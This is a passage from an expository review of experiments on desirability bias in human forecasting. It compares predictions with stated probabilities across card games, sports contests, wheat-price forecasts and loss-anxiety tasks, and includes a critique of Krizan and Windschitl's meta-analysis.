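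An experimenter could separate these possibilities by naming a team and paying some people if it wins and others if it loses. The team would stand out for both groups, but only one group would want it to win. The marked-card task works this way. In the computerised version, students predicted the critical card more often when it would bring a gain and less often when it would bring a loss, and salience alone can't explain both effects.

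The grid and jar experiments also compared gains with losses, so salience probably didn't hide a bias there, unless a possible loss attracts more attention than a possible gain. In the World Cup study and the stories with lottery tickets, people had stakes in opposing contestants, so salience could explain both positive results, although nobody has shown that it fully explains either.

### Lights, cards and hamburgers

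Pruitt and Hoge found a desirability bias in stated probabilities thirty years before Bar-Hillel and Budescu's article. Their participants watched a light flash in a random sequence and gave the probability that it would flash next, when a flash could lead to a cash prize. According to Krizan and Windschitl, participants gave higher probabilities when they wanted a flash, with a Hedges' g of 0.55. Among participants promised cash for accuracy, g was 0.35 and not statistically significant. The bias may have persisted despite this reward, since 0.35 is not a trivial effect and the study may have been too small to confirm it.

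Other participants in the same study predicted whether the light would flash. Krizan and Windschitl write that the bias was clearly smaller in probabilities than in these predictions, but the effect sizes in their table don't support this. The odds ratio for predictions was 2.1, while by the usual conversion a g of 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7 and a g of 0.35 to about 1.9. Krizan and Windschitl had to estimate the g values from published test statistics, so small differences mean little, but there doesn't appear to be a large gap.

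Price and Marquez got a different result with marked cards in 2005. Drawing a marked card gained or lost participants points towards prizes, and the researchers did not reward accuracy, so participants had no financial reason to resist a hopeful answer. When participants predicted the card, they showed a small bias (odds ratio 1.3). When they stated probabilities, the effect was 0.02 in one study and −0.18 in another, neither significant. Price and Marquez also tried a five-point confidence scale, in case people can avoid bias only when they answer with a number, and again found no significant effect.

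Only one card experiment in Krizan and Windschitl's review found a bias in this kind of judgment. In 1998, Biner and colleagues gave people a chance to win a hamburger by picking the winning card out of ten, and made sure half of them were hungry. The hungry participants wanted the hamburger more and were more confident of picking the winning card (g = 0.40). Participants rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, which has no obvious point for a one-in-ten chance. They also picked the card themselves, so some of the hungry ones may have felt they could influence the result.

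### Infected beds and red counters

The survey of life events was the first of the five studies that Harris and colleagues published in 2017. In the other four, everyone judging a given risk received the same information about it, so differences between groups could not come from what people knew about their own lives or from the statistical artefacts that affect the surveys.

In the second study, 95 students at Cardiff University read about a hospital where some of the beds were contaminated with a drug-resistant virus that killed 75 percent of the people it infected. About half the students imagined that they were the patient, while the rest read about a patient called Sarah, who was also a student. Everyone saw grids in which black squares represented contaminated beds, and estimated the chance that the patient would get a contaminated bed. The grids were 5, 52 or 95 percent black. Students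 estimated a slightly higher risk for themselves than others did for Sarah, but the difference was not significant. Optimism should have made their estimates for themselves lower.

This comparison is a weak test of desire because nobody wants Sarah to catch a deadly virus either. The third study, with 389 people in the United States, also included outcomes that hardly mattered. Participants estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die. In one version, they had found $100 in the street and would lose it to a rich and rude stranger if the sixes came up. In the other, nothing depended on the throws. In a second problem, participants estimated how likely a container dropped from the air was to land on an underground watercourse. Depending on the version, its contents would poison a city's drinking water and kill thousands of people or make the water taste very slightly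 different.

Participants gave the bad outcomes higher probabilities than the neutral ones, the opposite of a desirability bias. Whether the loss would fall on the participant or on somebody else made no significant difference.

These stakes were imaginary, so the fourth study used real money. An experimenter approached 200 people on the campus of University College London and put six counters of different colours, one of them red, in a bag. Participants estimated the chance that a player would draw the red counter at least once in four draws, putting the counter back after each draw. Some participants received £5 beforehand and would have to return it if they drew the red counter. Others made the estimate for another player with £5 to lose, or for a game without money. The average estimate was 45.7 percent when the red counter would cost someone £5 and 37.2 percent when it would cost nothing.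 It made no difference whether the participant or another player could lose the money.

The experimenter noticed that many participants started to hand the £5 back even though they hadn't lost, apparently because they had never believed it was theirs. In the fifth study, the researchers therefore put the note in an envelope with a form telling participants that the money now belonged to them. They analysed the answers of 189 people who had understood the game. People gave higher estimates when they might lose £5 themselves than when another player might (p = 0.04), which is pessimism. But this time, estimates were not higher overall when money was at stake. Harris and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two studies and suspected it was random.

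Neither study with real money showed any sign of optimism. Harris and colleagues calculated that the data were 9 times more likely in the fourth study, and 11 times more likely in the fifth, if there was no optimism than if there was. These ratios depend on how much optimism one expects. They used a standard assumption that any optimism was as likely as not to exceed 0.7 standard deviations. Estimates in the fourth study had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so that threshold was about 17 points. The results are strong evidence against a bias that large but much weaker evidence against one of three or four points.

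### When the answer is on display

Bar-Hillel and Budescu recognised a problem with asking for probabilities in games of chance. Most people know that if half the cards in a deck are marked, the probability of drawing a marked card is 50 percent. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that participants may just copy the proportion they are given, in which case desire could have almost no effect on their answers. Participants may also think the experimenter is testing their arithmetic and so try to give an answer they can defend.

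Windschitl and colleagues point out that context can make even exact numbers seem larger or smaller, so desire might too. But a person who finds four out of ten encouraging can still write down 40 percent. If many people do this, a null result shows only that desire did not change the number they wrote.

If the objection is right, a bias should appear when people have less to copy. Three other sets of experiments in Krizan and Windschitl's review test this. In 2000, Price split participants into two arbitrary teams for a darts contest. Each participant threw one dart while the others watched, then judged how likely randomly chosen players from each team were to come closer to the bull's-eye. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than members of the other team did.

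In Klein's 1999 experiment, participants judged the chances in a contest at estimating numbers of dots, and would win $15 if a particular competitor won. Half of them judged without any evidence and showed no bias. The others first learned that the competitor they were judging had won the first of ten rounds, and they favoured the competitor who could win them money. One round is weak evidence, but people seem to have used it as an excuse to believe what they wanted. This is also a problem for Bar-Hillel and Budescu's conclusion, because people with the same evidence judged the chances differently depending on what they wanted.

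Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment used trivia contests. Participants earned more if their teammate beat a player from the other team. They judged their teammate's chances in ten easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and ten hard ones, such as baroque music. They were too optimistic about the easy categories and too pessimistic about the hard ones, so there was no overall bias towards their teammate. Focalism could explain both errors. For example, a participant may think that her teammate knows little about baroque music and forget that the opponent probably knows just as little.

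The table gives the effect sizes Krizan and Windschitl calculated. Positive numbers mean people gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they wanted. When a row has two values, they come from separate experiments, except in the flashing lights row, where the second value is for participants offered a reward for accuracy.

| Task | What participants had to go on | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cards (Price and Marquez) | Stated number of marked cards | 0.02, −0.18 |
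| Coloured grids (Bar-Hillel and Budescu) | The grid itself | 0.13, −0.45 |
| Jar of beads (Bar-Hillel and Budescu) | The jar itself | −0.63 |
| Flashing light (Pruitt and Hoge) | Earlier flashes | 0.55, 0.35 |
| Stories with a lottery ticket (Bar-Hillel and Budescu) | Descriptions of both contestants | 0.15 |
| Darts (Price) | One throw by each player | 1.30, 0.67 |
| Estimating dots (Klein) | One round, or nothing | 0.71 |
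| Trivia teams (Krizan and Windschitl) | The category | −0.21 |

The pattern supports the objection. None of the three tasks at the top, where the proportion was stated or visible, produced a significant bias towards the desired outcome. Four of the other five did, at least when participants weren't paid for accuracy. The null results with cards, grids and beads are also the main reason the pooled effect for likelihood judgments in games of chance is close to zero.

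The large effect sizes for the darts contests can mislead, however, because a shift of a few percentage points produces a large g when people's estimates are close together. Besides making people want their team to win, team membership may also lead them to think better of their teammates' skill or just pay more attention to them.

Copying can't fully explain the results with grids and beads. If participants had simply reported the proportion they saw, their estimates would have been about the same for gains and losses, but two of the experiments found a difference of about half a standard deviation, in the opposite direction from wishful thinking. Harris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people judged a girl more likely to pick a bad apple if the marked squares in a grid stood for deadly apples rather than sour ones. So consequences can affect people's estimates even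 when a grid shows them the proportion.

The dice and counter problems in the 2017 studies avoid the copying problem more clearly, because participants had to combine several chances. The correct answer to the dice problem is 13 percent, while the average estimate was about 23 percent. For the counters, the correct answer is 52 percent, but the averages were well below that, and individual estimates varied widely. Participants could easily have shifted their answers towards the outcome they wanted, but they didn't. However, both problems look like arithmetic exercises, so participants may have been trying to find the correct answer rather than asking themselves what they expected.

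The stories, the Dow Jones question and the World Cup games avoid both problems, since nobody could copy or calculate the answer. None of them gives a clear null result. Estimates about the stories showed no bias when the stakes were imaginary and a small bias when they were real, the $20 reward may have suppressed a bias about the Dow Jones, and the World Cup estimates did shift, for reasons still in dispute. The evidence that desire doesn't shift stated probabilities is therefore strongest for questions with a known or calculable answer, and weak for questions that require judgment. Experiments with ambiguous evidence have also found shifts in stated probabilities.

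People's interpretation of a vague word for a probability can depend on what they want to happen. In an experiment that Cohen and Wallsten reported in 1992, participants had another participant's description of the chance that a spinner would land on white, such as "likely", instead of a number. They took the description to mean a higher probability when white would win them money than when it would lose them money.

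An average effect near zero can also hide biases in individuals. In 1966, Paul Slovic asked people to judge the probable contents of bags of chips and promised them money if the bags held a particular mixture. Some participants consistently overestimated the chance of that mixture, while others consistently underestimated it. The underestimates were most noticeable when Slovic also paid for accuracy.

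## Comparisons of predictions with stated probabilities

People who will win a dollar if a marked card is drawn often predict that one will be drawn, but when experimenters ask for a probability instead, the dollar usually makes little difference to their answer. Krizan and Windschitl measured this contrast by pooling experiments in their 2007 review. They separated games of chance from "naturalistic events", such as contests and share prices, which do not depend on chance alone. They also separated outcome predictions from likelihood judgments, which included ratings of confidence as well as stated probabilities. They found experiments on every combination except predictions about naturalistic events.

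| Events | Kind of answer | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Predictions | 12 | 841 | OR = 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgments | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Naturalistic | Predictions | 0 | – | – | – |
| Naturalistic | Likelihood judgments | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 40 percent of people predict an outcome when it would cost them money, about 60 percent predict it when it would win them money. It does not mean that one person's probability estimate rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, or to 90 percent (40 multiplied by 2.26). The ratio compares people who would gain from the outcome with people who would lose from it, so the effect of either stake relative to having no stake is about half as large. If 50 percent of participants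 with no stake would predict a marked card, the prospect of a gain might raise that to 60 percent and the prospect of a loss might lower it to 40 percent.

Krizan and Windschitl also converted all the results for games of chance to odds ratios to compare predictions directly with likelihood judgments. The odds ratio was 2.26 for predictions and 1.01 for likelihood judgments, a highly significant difference (p < 0.001).

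Small changes in belief that reverse predictions can't explain the difference between the two results, because Hedges' g measures shifts in standard deviations, so a shift of a few points can still produce a large g. If people formed a single estimate and predicted whatever they thought was more than 50 percent likely, an odds ratio of 2.26 in their predictions would, by the usual conversion, correspond to a g of about 0.45 in their estimates. That would be a shift of 4.5 points if the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 points, and less than one point if the standard deviation was 2. The pooled g for likelihood judgments was 0.01, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.12. The participants who made predictions must therefore have done something other than report which side of 50 percent their estimate fell on.

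Part of the reason may be that participants can't give a neutral answer when they make a prediction. A participant who wants to resist her own wishes can write "50 percent" for an evenly split deck, but if she has to predict a card, she must choose marked or unmarked. She could be even-handed only by remembering how often she predicted marked cards in decks where they would win her money and matching that rate in decks where they would lose her money, as Krizan and Windschitl point out, but few people would keep such a tally.

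### Even decks and rewards for accuracy

Krizan and Windschitl also checked whether the bias in games of chance depended on how likely the outcome was or on whether the researchers encouraged accuracy.

| Studies of games of chance | Samples | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, 10% chance of the outcome | 7 | OR = 2.55 | 1.17 to 5.54 |
| Predictions, 30% chance | 9 | OR = 2.67 | 1.74 to 4.10 |
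| Predictions, 50% chance | 9 | OR = 4.26 | 3.15 to 5.76 |
| Predictions, 70% chance | 9 | OR = 3.34 | 2.01 to 5.57 |
| Predictions, 90% chance | 7 | OR = 3.89 | 1.76 to 8.56 |
| Predictions, accuracy incentive | 5 | OR = 2.09 | 1.39 to 3.15 |
| Predictions, no accuracy incentive | 7 | OR = 2.31 | 1.88 to 2.83 |
| Likelihood judgments, accuracy incentive | 4 | g = −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Likelihood judgments, no accuracy incentive | 5 | g = 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.18 |

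The odds ratio was highest when the chance was 50 percent, but the differences between the five proportions were not significant (p = 0.42). Krizan and Windschitl warn against reading much into that result. The same people predicted cards from all the decks, but the test treated them as different people for each deck, which makes real differences harder to detect.

The odds ratios also understate how much more desire affected predictions with even decks. Suppose that, without any stakes, people would predict marked cards about as often as marked cards occur. With an even deck, an odds ratio of 4.26 would mean that 67 percent predict a marked card when they want one and 33 percent when they don't. With a deck that is 10 percent marked, an odds ratio of 2.55 would mean that 15 percent predict one when they want it and 7 percent when they don't. Desire would change the predictions of about a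 third of the participants with the even deck and less than a tenth with the 10 percent deck.

All five of these odds ratios are higher than the overall figure of 2.26. This may be partly because the two analyses included slightly different studies, but odds ratios also shrink when researchers average over decks with different proportions of marked cards. Suppose a stake triples the odds of predicting a marked card in every deck. If 10 percent of people would otherwise predict a marked card from one deck and 90 percent from another, the stake raises these figures to 25 and 96 percent. The average rises from 50 to 61 percent, an odds ratio of only about 1.5. Some of the results behind the overall figure were averages of this kind, including Irwin's 61 and 48 percent, so 2.26 is probably too low as a measure of the bias with any single deck.

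Accuracy incentives made no significant difference to predictions or stated probabilities, but there were far too few studies to show that incentives don't matter. For predictions, the confidence intervals are consistent with incentives having lowered the odds ratio from 2.31 to about 1.3, which would remove most of the effect, or having raised it to about 3.3. Krizan and Windschitl called it premature to conclude that incentives have no influence.

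### Problems with the pooled figures

Krizan and Windschitl used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect and that results differ only because of sampling error. Their figures for likelihood judgments don't fit that assumption. If it held, the statistic Q would be roughly one less than the number of studies. For the nine samples in games of chance, Q should have been about 8, but they report 28.2. The excess of 20.2, divided by 28.2, gives an I-squared of about 72 percent, which is the share of the variation between studies that sampling error does not explain. I-squared is 79 percent for naturalistic events but only 27 percent for predictions, where the variation between studies was not significant.

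When studies disagree this much, a fixed-effect model makes the pooled figure look more precise than it is. A rough alternative is to give each sample equal weight and estimate the uncertainty from how much the results differ. This hardly changes the result for predictions, where the odds ratio is 2.1 with an interval from 1.7 to 2.6. For likelihood judgments in games of chance, the average g is still 0.01, but the interval widens to between −0.30 and 0.31. The upper limit corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.75, so the two intervals overlap slightly. The difference between predictions and likelihood judgments is still significant by this method, but the nine samples no longer rule out a modest bias in likelihood judgments.

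Weighting the studies equally changes the figure for naturalistic events much more, raising the average g from the published 0.20 to 0.52, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.24. The published figure is lower because the studies that received the most weight found the least bias. The five studies covered darts, trivia contests, dot counting and court cases, and their results varied so widely, from −0.21 to 1.30, that the average is a poor guide to the bias in a new situation.

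Missing data, by contrast, raised the pooled figures. Krizan and Windschitl had to leave out four experiments because the reports lacked the information needed to calculate an effect size, and none of the four had found a significant bias. Two of them concerned naturalistic events. If both were included with an effect of zero and average weight, the pooled g for such events would fall from 0.20 to about 0.14.

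Krizan and Windschitl also had to reconstruct many of the effect sizes they did include. Only one of the reports on predictions gave odds ratios, so they calculated the rest from published percentages. For several of the likelihood studies, including three of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's, they worked backwards from the results of significance tests. Some of the participant numbers are inconsistent. The studies of predictions with and without accuracy incentives total 731 people, but the overall analysis lists 841. For likelihood judgments they total 358, but the overall analysis lists 286.

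A more basic problem is that studies of predictions and studies of likelihood judgments mostly used different tasks. Every prediction in the pooled data concerned cards or flashing lights, while many of the likelihood judgments concerned grids or beads. Some of the gap between 2.26 and 1.01 could therefore come from the tasks rather than the questions. In the few experiments that asked both questions about the same cards, the bias appeared in predictions and mostly disappeared in probabilities. But the researchers had told participants the proportion of marked cards, so participants could repeat that number as their probability.

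In 2009 Krizan and Windschitl described the direct evidence for wishful thinking up to their 2007 review as "at best, mixed". Later pooled results have not replaced that review's comparison of predictions with likelihood judgments. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* includes a meta-analysis, but it covers only predictions about the car races and robot games in that article. Researchers writing in 2023 still cited the 2007 figures for the difference between predictions and likelihood judgments.

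### A basketball game with ten seconds left

A better comparison would ask people about the same event, vary only the question, and give them no number to copy. *People express more bias in their predictions than in their likelihood judgments* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2023) reports several such experiments. They also included predictions about naturalistic events, which had been missing in 2007.

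In one experiment, 269 students at the University of Iowa watched about six minutes of a 2010 women's college basketball game between a red team and a white team. The experimenter flipped a coin to assign each student to a team and promised the student a candy bar if that team won. This was enough to make students care who won. On a scale from 1 (definitely hope red wins) to 5 (definitely hope white wins), those assigned to the red team averaged 1.7 and those assigned to the white team averaged 4.2.

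The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Half the students said which team they thought would win, and the other half said which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between red and white. The two questions should have the same answer, since the best prediction is the more likely outcome.

Of the students asked to predict the winner, 75.4 percent chose their own team, compared with 48.9 percent of those asked which team was more likely to win. In the prediction group, 76 percent of the red team's supporters and 26 percent of the white team's supporters said that red would win. The odds ratio is about 9, much higher than in most card experiments. In the likelihood group, 71 percent of red's supporters and 69 percent of white's said that red was more likely to win, so the candy bar made no detectable difference there.

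The contrast came almost entirely from supporters of the white team. Most students thought the red team was better placed because it was ahead, so its supporters could name it in answer to either question without ignoring the evidence. Among the white team's supporters, 74 percent named their team when asked for a prediction, but only 31 percent did when asked which team was more likely to win. Because students were randomly assigned one of the questions, this implies that at least four in ten of the white team's supporters would have predicted a win for a team they did not consider more likely to win.

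### A race with a steady leader

The researchers had not expected the result to depend on which team was behind, so they tested it again with another event and registered their hypothesis in advance. They showed 331 students a series of still pictures from a Spartan Race, an endurance obstacle race. A runner named Hobie led throughout, with another named Cody close behind. Each student believed that she had picked one of the two runners by choosing between two closed boxes, but the assignment was random. If her runner won, she would look at and rate animal memes or pictures of winning athletes. If he lost, she would write about a time when she had lost a competition or an opportunity.

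The pictures stopped at the last obstacle. One group predicted the winner, a second chose which runner was more likely to win, and a third answered the likelihood question on a six-point scale from "Hobie Call is much more likely to win" to "Cody Moat is much more likely to win". Park and colleagues counted each answer on the scale as favouring one runner or the other. They excluded 17 students who could not remember which runner was theirs, leaving 314. The table shows the percentage who favoured their own side in the game and in the race.

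| Event and question | Supporters of the side ahead | Supporters of the side behind | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: who will win | 76.3 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| Game: who is more likely to win | 70.5 | 31.1 | 48.9 |
| Race: who will win | 82.6 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Race: who is more likely, two options | 84.7 | 44.2 | 67.6 |
| Race: who is more likely, six-point scale | 84.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |

As the researchers had expected, the type of question affected only the answers of Cody's supporters, who favoured Cody about twice as often in predictions as in likelihood judgments. About four in five of Hobie's supporters favoured Hobie whichever question they answered.

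In the race, unlike the basketball game, the likelihood judgments were clearly biased too. Fewer than half of Cody's supporters called him more likely to win, but only about 15 percent of Hobie's supporters did, though both groups had seen the same pictures. The odds ratios for the two likelihood questions work out to 4.4 and 3.6. Both are smaller than the odds ratio of 22 for predictions about the race, but larger than the pooled odds ratio of 2.26 for predictions in games of chance. The race therefore supports the claim that likelihood judgments are less biased than predictions, but contradicts any claim that they are unbiased.

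Both likelihood questions used words, even the one with a six-point scale, but Park and colleagues also included numeric likelihood questions later in both sessions. Students' stakes had no significant effect on the numeric answers in the basketball game but had a clear effect in the race (p < 0.001), which matches the pattern in the verbal answers. The p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how many percentage points the answers moved. Students had also already made a forecast in another format, so someone who had just predicted that Cody would win may have chosen a number to match.

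Park and colleagues could not say why likelihood judgments were biased in the race and not in the game, but they suggest one possible reason. Students in the race study knew from the start that they would have to make a prediction, while students in the basketball study did not. The race students may therefore have looked for signs that their runner would win while they were still watching, so their view of the race would already have been biased when they read the likelihood question. This is only a guess, because the two studies differed in many other ways, but researchers could test it by repeating either study and telling only half the participants in advance that they will make a prediction.

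As in the World Cup studies, every student had a stake in one of two opposing sides, so salience could explain some or all of the bias in the likelihood judgments. It explains less convincingly why predictions were more biased, because students saw the pictures before learning which question they would get, and their own runner stood out just as much in all three groups.

### Why the wording of the question matters

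In both the game and the race, the bias in predictions and the bias in likelihood judgments differed in size even when both questions offered only two options. This is evidence against an assumption in Windschitl and colleagues' biased-guessing account. They had assumed that likelihood judgments escape the bias because researchers usually collect them on a scale with many points, where a participant can choose 45 or 55 percent instead of choosing arbitrarily between two answers. In the race, likelihood judgments were also about as biased with two options as with six, and the difference was not significant.

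Park and colleagues therefore proposed that people interpret the two questions differently. In their view, people hear a request for a prediction as leaving some room for a hunch, because even a good prediction may fail, while a question about likelihood sounds more like a request to assess the evidence. Someone whose runner is behind can therefore take her hopes into account when she makes a prediction, but should admit that the runner is behind when she judges likelihood. This would explain why which question was asked affected only supporters of the side that was behind, since the evidence already matched everyone else's hopes.

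To check the first step of this explanation, the researchers asked 101 people to imagine a coworker asking either which team would win an evenly matched football game or which team was more likely to win. Participants rated what the coworker wanted on a scale from 1 (an assessment) to 5 (a hunch), then rated the other question. The average was 3.34 for the question about which team would win and 2.88 for the question about which was more likely to win, a small difference (d = 0.22). The true difference may be even smaller, because participants who read that the coworker "had asked a slightly different question" could have assumed that the researchers wanted a different answer.

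A small follow-up to the basketball study is a problem for the explanation that people show less bias when they think they should assess the evidence. The original likelihood question had asked students for their "best assessment", while the prediction question had asked for "your prediction". To test whether this wording caused the difference, Park and colleagues asked 53 more people which team would win and told them to give their best assessment. Of these, 77.3 percent still predicted a win for their own team. They concluded that the wording had not mattered. But if the explanation were right, explicitly asking for an assessment should have reduced the bias. With only 53 participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate reduction, though not one large enough to bring the figure down to the 48.9 percent they had found for likelihood judgments.

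The word "more" was another possible explanation, because asking which runner is "more likely" to win may prompt people to compare the two, while asking "Which competitor will win the race?" does not. The researchers repeated the race study, assigned everyone to Cody, and kept the 354 of 480 participants who remembered their runner and enough details of the race. Of those asked for a prediction, 66 percent chose Cody, compared with 41 percent of those asked who was "more likely" to win and 44 percent of those asked who was "likely" to win. On a six-point scale without the word "more", 42 percent favoured him. The word made no significant difference.

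The experiments therefore show that asking for a prediction increases the bias, but they give weaker support to the distinction between hunches and assessments. In a 2020 conference poster, *Influence of Expectation Metric on Desirability Bias*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues had put the idea slightly differently, suggesting that a prediction prompts people to take a stance. A student who names the white team may have no hunch at all and may be showing loyalty, like a fan who says her team will win. On either version, the extra bias arises mainly when people choose their answer, because they had seen nearly all the evidence before they knew what the question would be. The question may still have affected which parts of the game they then recalled.

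People seem to accept that the two answers can differ. In another study by the same researchers, participants imagined that their prediction conflicted with their own judgment of which team was more likely to win. They found this less odd when the prediction favoured a team they liked than when it favoured one they disliked or didn't care about. Professionals sometimes give conflicting answers too. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by A. V. Milkov in which many petroleum specialists predicted success for exploration wells to which they had given a chance below 30 percent. The study shows that a specialist's prediction can be a poor guide to the probability she would state, but it does not show that desire was the cause, because it did not vary what the specialists stood to gain.

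Park and colleagues see the appeal of counting only a bias in likelihood judgments as wishful thinking, since a prediction may express loyalty or a whim rather than what the person expects. But they think this definition may be too narrow, because people may act on their predictions. The basketball study included a choice based on earlier experiments, in which people had often prepared as if the outcome they wanted would happen. The students' choices closely followed the pattern of their predictions, and the poster reports that the difference between the prediction and likelihood questions also appeared in this behaviour.

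That result does not show that predictions are a better measure of belief. The students made the choice after their forecast, and naming a winner may have led them to act in line with their answer. To find out whether people act on a biased expectation they already hold, researchers would have to observe the choice before asking for any forecast.

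## Experiments that pay for accuracy while giving people a stake

Economists who study desirability bias usually pay participants for accurate answers as well as giving them a stake in the outcome. Some of these experiments found no bias, as did most of the card experiments that asked for probabilities. Others found a bias when participants had to interpret charts or images themselves, and in two of these the bias appeared in numerical judgments.

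### Forecasting the price of wheat

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, recruited 145 Oxford students from outside economics, finance and business. He showed them charts presented as past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price on day 100. The charts were made from old share prices, rescaled to lie between £4,000 and £16,000. About half the students were "Farmers", who would sell wheat on day 100 and so gained from a high price. The rest were "Bakers", who would have to buy wheat and so gained from a low price.

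Each student forecast 12 charts, and Mayraz paid for one of them, chosen at random. In most sessions students received £1 for every £1,000 of imaginary profit, so the price alone could earn them up to £12. They also received £4 for taking part and an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. Students gave the price they expected and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and a formula turned these into a bell-shaped probability distribution. The bonus was larger when this distribution gave more probability to the actual price. A student who didn't mind risk would therefore earn the most on average by reporting what she believed.

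Farmers' forecasts averaged £452 higher than Bakers' (p = 0.0002), a difference of less than 4 percent of the price range. Mayraz's regression results imply a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, close to the pooled g of 0.20 that Krizan and Windschitl found for likelihood judgments about naturalistic events. The £452 figure is based on the 132 students who said afterwards that they had always reported their best guess. Including the other 13 reduces it to £390.

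The true gap in beliefs may be larger than the gap in forecasts. Farmers profit when the price is high, so a Farmer who dislikes risk may forecast a lower price than she expects, to earn the accuracy bonus when her profit is low. A Baker who dislikes risk would do the reverse. The charts may also have narrowed the gap. An arrow on the Farmers' charts marked their production cost of £4,000, while one on the Bakers' charts marked the £16,000 they would get for their bread. If students anchored on these numbers, Farmers' forecasts would have been too low and Bakers' too high.

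The gap was wider for less predictable charts, at £635 for the six charts on which students were least confident and £269 for the other six. Students who found a chart unpredictable may have just named a price they would like, as Rotter had suspected of participants in the card experiments. Mayraz reasoned that, if so, the least confident students should have shown the widest gap. But the gap was £276 among the less confident half of students and £628 among the more confident half. This counts against the objection, although the difference between the halves was not significant at the 5 percent level.

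*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate Mayraz's result in 2022 but found apparent pessimism instead.

### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann and colleagues noticed that laboratory studies had mostly offered people gains, while studies of wishful thinking in everyday life usually concern things people fear, such as disease. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants to test whether people think wishfully to relieve anxiety. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) described the first four in a working paper with the same title, and the figures below for those four come from that paper.

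In each round, participants saw one of two patterns, such as stripes tilted left or right, and said which one it was. One pattern was dangerous. When it appeared, participants faced a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within eight seconds, whatever they answered. The researchers changed which pattern was dangerous during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result. They measured the bias as the percentage of harmless patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous ones.

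| Task | Participants | Possible harm | Bonus for accuracy | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one briefly flashed pattern | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 |
| Tilt of one briefly flashed pattern | 221 | Loss of 10p or £5 | 10p or £8 | 17 |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | 426 | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 | 4.4 |
| More common colour among 100 dots | 409 | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 | 8.5 |

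The bias was statistically significant in all four experiments, and it was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest tilts but about 2.5 points, and not significant, for the easier ones.

The experiments included rounds in which participants could not lose money, to test whether fear made people less accurate without any wishful thinking. In the second experiment, participants identified 71.2 percent of patterns correctly in these safe rounds. When money was at risk, they correctly identified 60.3 percent of dangerous patterns and 77.0 percent of harmless ones. A general loss of accuracy could explain the lower score on dangerous patterns, but not the higher score on harmless ones.

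Another worry was that people might think they could prevent a loss by giving the right answer. In the three experiments with losses, 77 percent of participants correctly said afterwards that the pattern alone determined whether they could lose money. The bias was 8.3 points both for them and for the other participants.

Some participants were more biased than others, and these differences were fairly stable. In the experiments with losses, participants' bias in odd-numbered rounds correlated with their bias in even-numbered rounds at 0.46 to 0.64. Most participants leaned towards the harmless pattern, but some leaned the other way.

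### Choices and confidence ratings

In the experiments with losses, participants only chose between two answers, which is closer to predicting an outcome than to stating a probability. Participants who couldn't tell which way a pattern tilted may just have guessed the harmless answer.

The shock experiment also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, from 50 percent (a pure guess) to 100 percent, and rewarded honest ratings. A computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the participant's rating was at least that high, she won the prize only if her answer was correct. Otherwise, she won it with a probability equal to the number drawn. If someone is 60 percent sure but says 80, and the computer draws 70, she gets a 60 percent chance of the prize instead of a 70 percent chance, so exaggerating lowers her overall chance of winning.

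The researchers combined each choice and confidence rating into one probability, so someone who chose the wrong pattern with 70 percent confidence was counted as giving the correct one a probability of 30 percent. The bias in these probabilities was about as large as the bias in choices. If people had merely chosen the harmless pattern when guessing, and reported 50 percent confidence, those guesses would not have biased the probabilities. This is evidence that desire can shift a probability even when people are paid for accuracy. But participants were rating their own answers, and they may have exaggerated their confidence to justify their choices.

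### Losses compared with gains

In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues presented the monetary outcomes to 600 participants as either losses or gains. They found wishful thinking again with losses, but pessimism with gains. They suggest that fear of a loss drives wishful thinking more strongly than hope for a gain, which could explain why earlier experiments with gains had conflicting results.

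Some kinds of desirability bias can occur without fear of loss, however. In Windschitl and colleagues' computerised card task, students predicted a card more often when it would win them a dollar than when it was worth nothing. A possible loss also does not always produce the bias. People in Harris and colleagues' counter game did not underestimate the chance of losing their £5. They were solving a probability problem, while Engelmann's participants were identifying an image, so the effect of a loss may depend on the task.

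Making the loss larger also had little effect on the bias. In the second experiment, participants reported more anxiety when they could lose £5 than when they could lose 10p (4.15 against 3.39 on a five-point scale), but the bias rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If anxiety causes the bias, the bias does not seem to grow in proportion to the anxiety.

### Why larger bonuses made little difference

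Many economists treat wishful thinking as a trade-off. A hopeful belief feels good now but leads to worse decisions later, so people should deceive themselves less when mistakes cost more. Mayraz tested a well-known model of this kind, the optimal expectations model of Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. Applied to the wheat forecasts, it gives

bias ∝ κσ²/α

where κ is how strongly the student's earnings depend on the price, σ² is the variance of her belief (a measure of her uncertainty) and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. A bonus five times as large should therefore cut the bias to a fifth.

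Mayraz proposed a different model, in which desire distorts beliefs regardless of the cost:

q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

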